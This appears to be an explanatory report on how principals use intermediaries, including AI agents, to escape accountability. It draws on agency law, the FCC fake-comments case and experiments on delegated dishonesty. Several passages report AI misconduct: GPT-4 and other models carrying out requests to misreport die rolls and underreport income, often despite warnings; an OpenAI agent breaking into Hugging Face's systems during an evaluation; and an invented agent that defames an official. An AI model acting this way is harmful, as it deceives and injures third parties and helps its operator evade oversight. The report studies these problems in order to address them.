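# Accountability laundering through AI agents: how principals hide behind intermediaries and how agents can be kept traceable

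## Acting through others, and what it takes to hold someone to account

People and organisations do much of their business through others. A company signs contracts through its staff, and a politician raises money through a committee. Usually everyone can see who is behind the act, and that person answers for it. Sometimes, though, people use an intermediary so that nobody can pin the act on them. This is accountability laundering. The practice is far older than computers, and people have used employees, consultants, shell companies and networks of hijacked machines for it. They can now also use software that takes a goal from a person and works out the steps itself.

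The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf, or for whose benefit, an intermediary acts. The intermediary may be a person, an organisation or a machine. To be accountable, a principal must be identifiable, be required to explain their conduct to someone entitled to ask, and face consequences. A court can ensure all of this, and an employer, a regulator or an electorate can ensure part of it.

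### Two meanings of "agent"

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another. The usual American definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of judge-made law. Under this definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. By consenting, the agent takes on duties. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, singles out four: loyalty, disclosure of facts the principal would want to know, care, and obedience to lawful instructions.

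An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Experts have not settled on a definition, but IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, lists the usual parts. A model plans, written instructions set the agent's role, a memory stores earlier information, and tools let the agent act on other systems. Controls and logs can be added around these parts. How much damage an agent can do depends on its tools, its permissions and how often a human has to approve a step. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, set a fairly low bar for inclusion: among other things, an agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own and be able to change things on a computer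 as well as produce text.

Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer scientists and lawyers both worry about giving incomplete instructions to agents. But an AI agent, unlike a legal agent, cannot consent or owe a duty, because it is not a legal person. Cheong and colleagues mark the difference by capitalizing "Agent" when they mean the legal role.

Much of the writing that applies agency law to AI also takes the principal's perspective and focuses on whether the user can trust the software to be loyal and careful. Accountability laundering poses the opposite problem, because the harm falls on an outsider and the principal may be happy with how the agent behaved.

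### The ordinary rule

Anyone who acts through another person is ordinarily responsible for the act. In contract law, this depends on the agent's authority. A contract binds the principal if the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal had conveyed, that the principal wanted it made. It also binds the principal if the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority. Under the American Law Institute's text, an undisclosed principal cannot avoid liability by relying on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would have assumed.

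Employment is the standard case of liability for wrongs that someone else commits, such as defamation or personal injury. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer is liable for the wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. The encyclopedia entry *Respondeat Superior* traces the doctrine to seventeenth-century England and notes that it gives the injured person a better chance of collecting damages. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Second) of Agency on Respondeat Superior* explains that liability rests on the relationship between the employer and the person who did the harm, so the employer need not have been careless. The employee also remains liable, so the victim can sue both.

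The rule covers only employees acting within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope when the employee takes an independent course that serves no purpose of the employer. A worker counts as an employee if the principal controls, or has the right to control, the "manner and means" of their work. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency relationship ever existed, or that the agent exceeded its authority.

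The employment rule fits AI agents badly. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, reasoned in July 2026 that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that there can therefore be no vicarious liability for what an AI does, though there can be for a person who negligently misuses one. Contract law is simpler. Under UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template that the UN's trade-law body offers to national legislatures, an automated system's action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An unexpected outcome does not by itself change this. The rule would protect someone who did business with an AI agent, but not a stranger whom the agent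 defamed, because the stranger has no contract to rely on.

### Four links between an act and a principal

To hold a principal to account, an injured party must establish four links: identity, control, fault and reach. This framework is this report's own, and no court uses it as a test. Legal doctrines often combine two of the links, but the framework helps show what a given intermediary does for the person using it.

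Identity means knowing who the principal is. The name on an account, a letter or a company register may belong only to the intermediary.

Control connects that principal to the act, meaning that the principal directed the intermediary or at least had the power to direct or stop it. Benefit alone is weak evidence, because people often profit from things they played no part in.

Fault depends on whether the principal intended the harm, knew about it, or failed to take precautions that a reasonable person would have taken. Some rules don't require the principal to be at fault. Under respondeat superior, for example, an employer is liable for an employee's fault even without any fault of its own.

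Reach is the power to impose a consequence. A judgment achieves little against a company with no assets, or against someone in a country whose courts will not enforce it.

The links can fail separately. Investigators may know which foreign official ordered a break-in but have no way to punish them. A rich local firm may be within a court's reach, but nobody can show that it paid for a smear. A principal usually needs to break only one link to avoid being held to account. It has deniability when it can deny a link and nobody can show that the denial is false.

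### Who stands around an AI agent

A human intermediary usually knows who hired them, but the equivalent information about an AI agent is split across the records of several companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) sets out who holds which part. Its model includes the operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent), the agent itself, the model provider (the company that hosts the AI model) and the victim. Many operators also rent the machine the agent runs on, which adds a hosting company.

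| Party | Its part in the act | What it can typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Sets the goal, connects the tools, holds the account with the model provider | The instructions, and as much of the agent's activity as the operator cares to record |
| Agent software | Passes outside content to the model and carries out the resulting actions | Nothing in its own right; any logs belong to the operator |
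| Model provider | Hosts the model and answers each call | Text in and out, time, session and account, but not the actions that follow |
| Hosting company | Rents out the server | The customer's account and network traffic, but seldom the purpose |
| Site acted upon | Receives the posts, messages or clicks | The actions, the accounts and network addresses they came from, but not the model account |

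The operator is often the principal, but not always. If a client pays a consultant who runs the agent, the operator is one more intermediary. Other companies further back built the model, the tools and the application. Staufer and colleagues worry that with so many layers "no single entity bears clear responsibility". But IMDA tells the organisations it advises that if they deploy agents, they remain accountable for what the agents do, no matter how many suppliers they use.

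Chocron and colleagues write that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, and that investigators can already trace a single incident by combining platform records, payment trails and legal orders. They doubt that anyone can do this as fast as agents may generate incidents. Even a single incident can be difficult to trace. When an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could see odd activity inside its own evaluation. Attribution, meaning the discovery of who was behind the act, came only when the two investigations connected.

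Agent products offer little help in tracing who is responsible. Staufer and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 agents they studied had no documented practice of disclosing by default that the user was an AI. Only seven published the stable identifiers and network addresses that would let a website verify them, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, but such a signature proves only which product sent a request, not which customer was using it. When an operator runs an openly available model on their own hardware, the model provider is not involved and has no records of the use.

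### One planning official, three intermediaries

Suppose a property developer wants permission for a block of flats, but one planning official keeps recommending refusal, so the developer wants her discredited. In each version of this invented case, posts under false names wrongly accuse her of taking bribes, and she wants to hold the person behind the accusation to account.

In the first version, the developer orders an employee to write the posts. If the site's records identify the employee, payroll records connect that employee to the developer. The developer clearly has control, because they direct how the employee works. The order shows intent, though the official may not need to prove intent, since an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. The company owns land that a court can reach. The developer could still say that the employee was pursuing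 a private grudge, but that is hard to believe when the posts served the developer's application so well. Identity is probably the hardest thing to prove, if the employee hid their tracks carefully. But the employee is also a witness with a job and savings to lose, and may decide to talk.

In the second version the developer hires a consultant and says "solve the problem". Now the trail may stop at the consultant, who has a dozen clients and a confidentiality clause. Control is looser because the developer asked for a result and left the methods open, so the consultant probably does not count as an employee under the manner-and-means test. The consultant may still be a legal agent if the developer kept a right of control, but the official has to argue that. The evidence of fault weakens most, because a developer would also say "solve the problem" to a consultant who was going to redraw the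 plans with fewer storeys. The official must show that this developer meant, or knew about, something worse. Reach hardly changes, since the developer still has the land and the official can sue and question the consultant.

In the third version, the developer gives an AI agent web access, an email address and several social media accounts, and tells it to "improve our chances of approval". The agent processes years of committee minutes, singles out the official as the main obstacle, and publishes the accusations before anyone at the company has read them.

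The information that could identify the developer is now split among several parties. The official sees the posts, the site has network addresses, and the model provider has an account name in a log that it has no reason to search. The developer had more control over this agent than over any consultant, because it chose the tools, could have required approval for every post, and could have switched the agent off. But it didn't choose any of the steps the agent took, and the companies that built the model and the application also shaped the agent's behaviour.

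Fault is the hardest link to establish. The instruction does not mention the official. In the consultant's case, at least one person decided to lie about her, and a court could ask whether the developer should be liable for that person's wrong. With the agent, there may be no such person, so she has to find fault in the developer's own conduct, such as giving an agent publishing tools and an open-ended goal without any human check.

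She can still reach the developer if she can identify it, but she has lost the intermediary as a target. Cheong and colleagues write that AI agents have "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake", so she cannot sue this one or frighten it into giving evidence.

In one respect, though, the AI agent hides the developer less well than the consultant does. The developer may have told the consultant to "solve the problem" over lunch, but gave the agent its goal in writing. If the agent ran on a hosted model, the provider probably logged that text under an account, along with the drafts of the posts. With a court order for those records, the official could learn more exactly what the developer asked for than any consultant would volunteer. She would need to know which provider to ask, and to ask before it deletes the log.

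A cautious developer could combine the second and third versions by telling a consultant to solve the problem and letting the consultant set up the agent. The provider's log would then show the consultant's account and none of the developer's words.

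## What accountability laundering is, and what it is not

Delegating a task is not in itself a way of dodging blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham tried to distinguish honest delegation from delegation used to dodge blame. They focused mainly on automated decision systems, but their account covers any intermediary.

### Agency laundering

Their main example is deliberately minor. A university lets department chairs decide the curriculum. One chair wants to drop "phlogiston studies" but doesn't want a fight with the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the decision to a committee of people she knows want the subject gone. When the losing side complains, she replies that it was the committee's decision.

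On their definition, a person launders their agency when five conditions all hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some area of activity. The chair has authority over the curriculum.
2. The person ensures that something else (a process, a person or an organisation) helps to cause what happens in that area. The committee does the work of cutting the subject.
3. The person credits this other thing, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. Appointing a committee implies that its members will weigh the evidence.
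4. By doing so, the person obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, the person fails to account adequately for events they are responsible for.

The name comes from money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business. The chair mixes her own decision with a committee's. Her decision to drop the subject may even have been right. According to Rubel et al., she did wrong by preventing her colleagues from demanding her reasons. As far as her colleagues can tell, she only has to explain why she appointed a committee.

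Merely blaming something else is therefore not laundering. A manager who says "the computer did it" has only denied responsibility, and anyone can ask who bought the computer and why. A launderer has already given the computer real work and vouched for it, so people question the computer instead of the launderer. The third condition is easy to meet with AI. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that an AI system's output looks more objective than it is because the people who see it are so far from the people who built the system.

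The fifth condition keeps honest delegation from counting as laundering. Suppose the chair knows that any full committee would drop the subject, but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. She then has to explain only the appointment, and she can do so truthfully. Both chairs want and foresee the same result, so whether either is laundering depends almost entirely on her motive. This is in tension with the same paper's remark that the definition seems to allow for inadvertent laundering.

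Rubel and colleagues discuss two ways the ride-hailing company Uber used software, and they count only the second as laundering. In the first, Uber's app reminded drivers that they were close to an earnings goal, which kept them on the road, and the company openly said that this was the purpose. In the second, the app predicted periods of high "surge" fares, which drew in more drivers and so made the high fares less likely. Uber's chief executive said that the market set the price, but Uber had designed the system that raised the drivers' hopes and then helped to disappoint them.

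### From agency to accountability

Everyone in the department knows who the chair is, and anyone who wants to complain can reach her. Her manoeuvre lets her avoid only one part of accountability, the duty to explain. Accountability laundering is broader. It means using an intermediary so that others cannot hold the principal to account for an act the principal is responsible for. This definition keeps the first and last conditions and loosens the ones between. The intermediary may break any of the four links (identity, control, fault and reach), and it need not seem neutral or reliable. For example, a network of hijacked computers hides the attacker even though nobody thinks the network is impartial.

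The extension adds principals whom nobody can name or whom nobody can punish. Rubel and colleagues mention in a footnote that money launderers also hide identities behind shell companies, but their definition doesn't include this.

A broader definition could include too many cases, such as investors in a limited company, whom the law deliberately protects from its debts. The requirement that the principal be responsible for the act excludes most of these cases, since a passive investor did not do what the company did. But this requirement also means that nobody can call something laundering without first arguing about who was responsible.

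### Four neighbouring ideas

Laundering presupposes that somebody is responsible, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. If neither the maker nor the parents could have foreseen this, it may be unjust to blame either of them. Nobody in the story is hiding anything. Rubel and colleagues change the case so that the maker sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. A maker who then pleads that machine learning is too opaque to predict is laundering accountability.

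The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the human nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Suppose an automated forklift hands control back to a warehouse worker half a second before it hits someone, and an inquiry wrongly blames the worker for reacting slowly. The company may never have planned this, whereas a launderer deliberately uses an intermediary to avoid blame. Laundering also works when nobody takes the blame.

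The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement that cuts people off from anyone who could change a decision that affects them. For example, an airline clerk tells a stranded passenger that policy forbids rebooking. The clerk cannot change the policy, and the passenger cannot contact whoever wrote it. The passenger doesn't blame the clerk, so this is not a crumple zone. The people who wrote the policy had full control over it, so there is no responsibility gap either. A sink can form unintentionally as an organisation adds rules and call centres. It becomes a means of laundering when a principal uses it to avoid answering for something.

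The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes this worse, because tasks are spread over people and machines that affect one another. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, gives an example with only two people. Carol's software speeds up a car whenever its sensors detect clear conditions, which sometimes turn out to be only a brief gap in fog. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car crashes only because of the software and the tyres together. Both contributions are known, but it is hard to decide how much of the crash to attribute to each.

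### Is there really a responsibility gap?

Of these four ideas, the gap matters most for AI agents, because an operator who can show that a gap exists has a complete defence. The argument in Matthias has three premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines lack that knowledge and control for some of what the machines do.
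3. Nobody else has them either.

If all three are true, nobody is responsible for those acts.

The first premise fits blame better than accountability. Kiener borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but the child's parents can still ask him what happened and what care he took, and it would be callous of him to reply that the death had nothing to do with him. On this view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener accepts that most philosophers don't recognise this as a form of moral responsibility, and presents it as the best explanation of such cases rather than as proven. If Kiener is right, an operator who could not have foreseen what an agent did may escape blame but still owes the victim an explanation.

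The second premise rests on how learning systems work. An expert system stores its rules in a form that a programmer can read and correct, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can interpret directly. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and some systems go on learning while in use. For example, the control system for the lifts in a 90-storey tower has to keep adapting as traffic changes. Matthias concludes that errors are an unavoidable part of the design, and that a maker cannot predict when a lift will strand a passenger.

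But the maker can predict that some lift will strand somebody. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical foresight because it doesn't guarantee against a particular error. That standard is too strict. Someone who speeds through a village doesn't know whom they will hit, and we blame them anyway. Likewise, the second premise is often true of a particular act but false of that kind of act. An operator may have no idea that an agent will accuse a particular official of taking bribes, but can easily foresee that an agent with several social media accounts and no human check might defame someone.

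This supports a common reply, that choosing to deploy what one cannot control is itself blameworthy. Matthias partly anticipates it. He grants that a lift maker might be at fault for failing to warn buyers of the dangers, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift did. He also argues that modern societies cannot do without learning machines and have collectively accepted their risks. One example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. It will badly frighten some healthy people with false diagnoses, but the alternative may be no diagnosis at all.

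That defence works for the cancer system but not for the property developer's agent, because the developer could have required approval for every post and the official never accepted any risk. Still, the reply doesn't close the gap completely. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions call for. Careless deployment is usually a lesser wrong than a deliberate lie. If the official has suffered the same harm that a deliberate lie would have caused, blaming the developer only for carelessness may seem too little.

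On the third premise, Kiener argues that the problem is too many responsible people. Engineers, testers, regulators, users, designers and safety consultants all contribute to a self-driving car's crash, and each had some duty to guard against one. Each person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are also responsible. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it helps a victim less. Each of twenty responsible people may refer her to the next, which makes it very easy for a principal to hide among them.

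Genuine gaps are therefore probably much rarer than the argument suggests. They arise only when a system that was reasonable to deploy causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A launderer will try to make an ordinary case of carelessness or intent look like a genuine gap.

### The objection to legal personhood for AI

The law could make such excuses easier. Schiavi, a bioethicist, argues in an essay for Undark (2026) that granting AI even limited personhood "risks formalizing the most dangerous escape hatch of the agentic era". Schiavi calls this "responsibility laundering" and treats personhood as a legal and ethical tool for allocating rights and accountability, regardless of a machine's inner nature. If the law gave duties to an AI agent, its operator could say "the agent did it" and be legally correct. A victim might then win a judgment against an agent that owned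 only what the operator had chosen to give it.

Legal personhood would create the escape that Schiavi fears if a statute made the AI agent liable in place of its operator, but not if it made both liable. Personhood might even remove one obstacle for victims. If an AI agent were a legal person, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reason for ruling out vicarious liability would no longer apply, and a court could in principle treat the agent's operator like an employer.

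### The fake comments on net neutrality

A case without an AI agent shows how the definition works. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites or charging more for faster access to them. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

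The broadband industry paid for a large share of them. Broadband for America, a non-profit group of senior executives from broadband companies and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign to generate comments supporting repeal. The group believed public support would help give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The Attorney General did not name the companies behind the money, but Common Dreams' *New York AG Reveals Telecom Giants Funded Secret Campaign* (2021) listed AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast among the group's members.

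Marketing firms known as lead generators were supposed to attract people with gift cards and other rewards and ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of the firms made up the responses instead, producing 8.5 million comments under the names of real people who had not agreed to them. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that one firm copied personal details stolen in a data breach.

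Only lead generators paid penalties. In 2021 Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000. The three had produced more than 5.3 million of the fake comments, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). In 2023 three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay a total of $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Techdirt complained in *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine* (2023) that the Attorney General had singled out the proxy firms and named none of the broadband companies.

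The Attorney General's office said it had found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud. It therefore did not find that they had broken New York law, although it said their conduct raised serious concerns. The campaign's organisers ignored red flags and hid the industry's involvement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021).

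Whether this was laundering depends on which act is being judged. The industry was clearly responsible for commissioning the campaign, and it used intermediaries to make paid support look like a spontaneous public response. Commissioning the campaign in this way meets all five of the original conditions and the broader definition.

The fabrication is harder to classify. If the funders believed they were buying real comments, their contractors cheated them, and the funders had no responsibility for the forgery to launder. But Rubel and colleagues hold that people can be responsible for what they could reasonably have found out, as well as for what they knew. By that standard, the ignored red flags count against whoever saw them, and against the funders if they knew of them or would have found them by ordinary checking. The public findings don't settle this.

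Fakery on its own is not laundering. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of the other fake comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The student invented supporters but, as far as anyone has shown, was not acting for a hidden principal. In the industry's case, investigators found the group that paid, traced its money and read its emails. They could not establish that the group was at fault, because several contractors stood between the people who wanted the comments and the people who forged them.

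## Experiments on delegated wrongdoing: who cheats, who complies, who is blamed

The organisers of the net neutrality campaign ignored signs that their contractors were forging comments. Nobody can rerun that campaign without the contractors to see what would have changed, but behavioural economists can set up a small version of the same temptation. They let volunteers gain money at someone else's expense, then vary whether the volunteers have to look at the harm, ask for it explicitly, or do it themselves.

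### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a "dictator game", in which one player decides what both players earn. In the basic version, the dictator could take $6 and leave the other player $1, or give both players $5. Most dictators (74%) chose the equal split.

In another version, dictators still knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but the screen did not show what the other player would get. The other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out which, at no cost.

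Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) reports that 44% of dictators never clicked to reveal the payoffs. Of those, 86% took the $6, accepting an even chance that they had left the other player with $1. Among dictators who clicked and found that the original payoffs applied, only 25% took the $6. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* (2025) puts the share of selfish choices at 63% in the hidden version, compared with 26% when everyone could see the payoffs.

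"Moral wiggle room" means features of a situation that let people act selfishly without looking selfish, either to others or to themselves. The dictators here plainly made the choice, but those who chose not to click and find out whether it would hurt anyone can deny fault by truthfully saying they didn't know.

The effect has held up, though it looks smaller now. Larson and Capra's 2009 comment, which has the same main title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, designed to stop even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this type. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the fall in the original experiment.

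Researchers disagree more about why people don't click. A dictator who hasn't clicked has no good reason to choose B, which costs a dollar and is as likely to hurt the other player as to help. Someone who skips the button out of boredom will therefore choose A too, and will look the same as someone who wanted an excuse.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tried to separate these motives by giving the same people three kinds of decision. In the first, they split money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they chose between a fair split and a more efficient one for two charities, so their own money was not at stake. The third also involved two charities, but one option was simply better. In each case people could leave some of the payoffs hidden. If ignorance were only an excuse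 for greed, it should have been common in the first decision and rare in the others. In fact people stayed ignorant 23% of the time in the first, 20% in the second and 13% in the third, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

When people's own money was at stake, about 41% of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who stayed ignorant only in that case. Another third came from people who ignored the information in all three decisions, which looks more like inattention. Even the 41% overstates the support for the excuse theory, since only about half of these people had chosen generously when they could see all the payoffs. Most of the rest were selfish either way and needed no excuse. So only about a fifth of the choices to stay ignorant came from people who were generous when they saw the payoffs but selfish when they could avoid seeing them.

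This makes it harder to prove fault from a principal's silence. A principal who never asked how an intermediary was getting results may have been avoiding the answer, which the law treats as wilful blindness, or may just not have been paying attention. But the person harmed loses the same amount in both cases.

### Hiring someone less scrupulous

In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals in a repeated dictator game either decided for themselves how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

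The principals did this mainly through their choice of agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) note in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that principals in this experiment tended to pick the agents who would give the least. A principal could therefore end up giving almost nothing without deciding to, just by preferring one agent to another. Agents who were generous with a principal's money risked losing the work. An organisation creates much the same competition when it keeps rehiring whichever contractor gets the best results and never asks how.

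Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), principals chose whether to make the decision or pass it to an agent, and those who kept it gave less than the agents did. The two results may both be right. Someone who intends to be selfish and doesn't mind doing it personally doesn't need an agent, so the people who keep the decision may be greedier than average. Delegation is most useful to people who want the money but dislike taking it themselves, and it works best for them when they can choose among several agents.

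Principals also seek out dishonest agents when those agents are machines. In a supplementary experiment for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed principals how various human and machine agents had behaved in the past and let them pick one. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

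### Four ways to instruct a machine

That experiment was a side study in the largest project so far on delegating dishonesty to AI. The project consisted of 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

Most of the studies used a die-roll task. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one cent per point. Nothing stopped them from lying. In the first two studies everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported all sixes earned 60. Because the rolls appeared on a screen, the researchers knew exactly who had lied. With a physical die, they could only have estimated how much lying occurred in the group.

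In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to do it for them. There were three ways to give the instructions. The second study, with 801 people, was the same except that those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half used the program. A later study replaced the program with a chatbot that took written instructions.

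| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated what the program should report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports (honest, somewhat dishonest or all sixes) for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| High-level goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |
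| Plain language | Wrote instructions to a chatbot or a person | About 75% by their own account, 60% according to human raters |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern. They explain that people feel moral discomfort when they have to see themselves as dishonest, and that this discomfort depends on how plainly they have to ask for the dishonest act. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". To cheat with the dial, they only have to turn it towards profit, and the program misreports without an explicit instruction to lie. The drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules was unexpected, because participants still had to spell out the lie. Handing over the act itself therefore seems to make some difference.

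The dial led to much more cheating, though the 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers drew the scale. They counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, so a person who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Random clicking can't be the whole explanation, because it would have put about one in six of the cheats at the "maximize profit" end, and the actual share was between a third and a half. The researchers also got similar results when they changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

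A participant who left the dial near the middle could say they had wanted the program to strike a reasonable balance, and perhaps some did. Nobody could prove they had meant it to lie. The planning official in the invented case had the same problem with the developer's agent. Vague instructions let a principal plausibly deny fault even when everyone knows who gave them and which machine carried them out.

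The results were less alarming, however, when principals gave instructions in ordinary language, as people now do with most AI agents. In the third study, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a chatbot and one for another person. They later reported what they had wanted, and by those reports about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is about the same as with explicit rules, even though people writing freely could have been as vague as they liked.

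The same study found no good evidence that people ask machines to cheat more often than they ask humans. A version based on tax evasion found a small difference. Principals wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and the human 85.0%. Since each principal wrote both instructions, some may have kept them consistent, which would hide part of any difference. Still, the danger seems to come more from particular interfaces, such as the dial, than from delegating to a machine.

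Other research on how people behave around machines is mixed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 experiments, which found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present, and a study in which people cheated about three times as often when dealing with a machine as with a human. In their own experiment, however, people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively. The experiment used a collective-risk game, in which group members must together contribute enough money or risk losing what they have left.

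The findings most likely conflict because the games differ. In the collective-risk game, a player who contributes nothing may lose money along with everyone else, so it makes sense to have the program contribute. In the die-roll task, participants lose nothing by lying.

### Who carries out a dishonest order

To test whether agents would act on dishonest instructions, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as agents and gave each four of the written instructions. They gave the same instructions to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents earned five cents for each report that matched what the principal had wanted, up to 50 cents, which gave them a reason to obey.

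When the principal asked for honesty, both humans and GPT-4 complied more than 96% of the time. When the principal asked for the maximum amount of cheating, humans complied with 42% of requests and GPT-4 with 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Many of the humans who refused reported the rolls honestly, though it cost them money.

The researchers checked whether the gap arose simply because principals worded their requests to the machine differently. It remained when they gave human agents the instructions written for the chatbot, and gave the chatbot the instructions written for humans, without telling either about the swap.

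The tax version raised the moral stakes a little. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross. Underreporting therefore took money from a charity that most of them said they supported. Compliance with requests for full cheating fell to 26% among humans and 61% for GPT-4, which was still more than twice as likely to comply.

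Replacing human agents with GPT-4 would roughly double the amount of full cheating, even if principals became no less honest. In the die-roll study, about 14% of the principals asked the chatbot for full cheating. At that rate, 100 principals would make 14 such requests. Human agents would carry out about six of them, and GPT-4 would carry out 13. Köbis and colleagues add that machines make delegation cheaper and therefore more common, which would increase the total further.

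A human intermediary is therefore also a check on the principal. In the invented case, the developer's employee might have refused to write that the official took bribes. A machine that obeys 93% of the time is a much weaker check.

The experimenters also tried to make the models refuse. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 with three warnings of increasing force. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second a specific statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third a flat prohibition: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user arrives, or at the end of the user's message.

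Without any warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three models complied with 98%. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under every warning. The three newer models usually kept cheating under five of the six warning arrangements, the exception being the flat prohibition at the end of the user's message. Warnings worked better in the tax version, where even the milder ones worked on most models if they came at the end of the user's message.

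In practice this is an awkward place for a warning. A principal who wants to cheat won't type a ban on cheating, so the company running the service would have to add one automatically. It would also have to know in advance what kind of dishonesty to forbid, which is easy for die rolls but hard for an agent that might do almost anything on the web.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey. The difference between models and humans is more likely to persist. Köbis and colleagues argue that a human agent who lies for someone else bears a moral burden and a machine does not. If so, a machine refuses only when its maker or operator has successfully trained or told it to, and an operator who runs an openly available model can leave those instructions out.

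Their other proposals concern the principal. They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know what the machine would do, and always giving people the option of doing the task themselves. That option would probably be popular, since in both the die-roll and tax versions, 74% of principals, including most of those who had cheated, said afterwards that they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

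### What other people can tell

So far the person to be fooled has mostly been the principal. Other experiments test how well a principal can fool outsiders.

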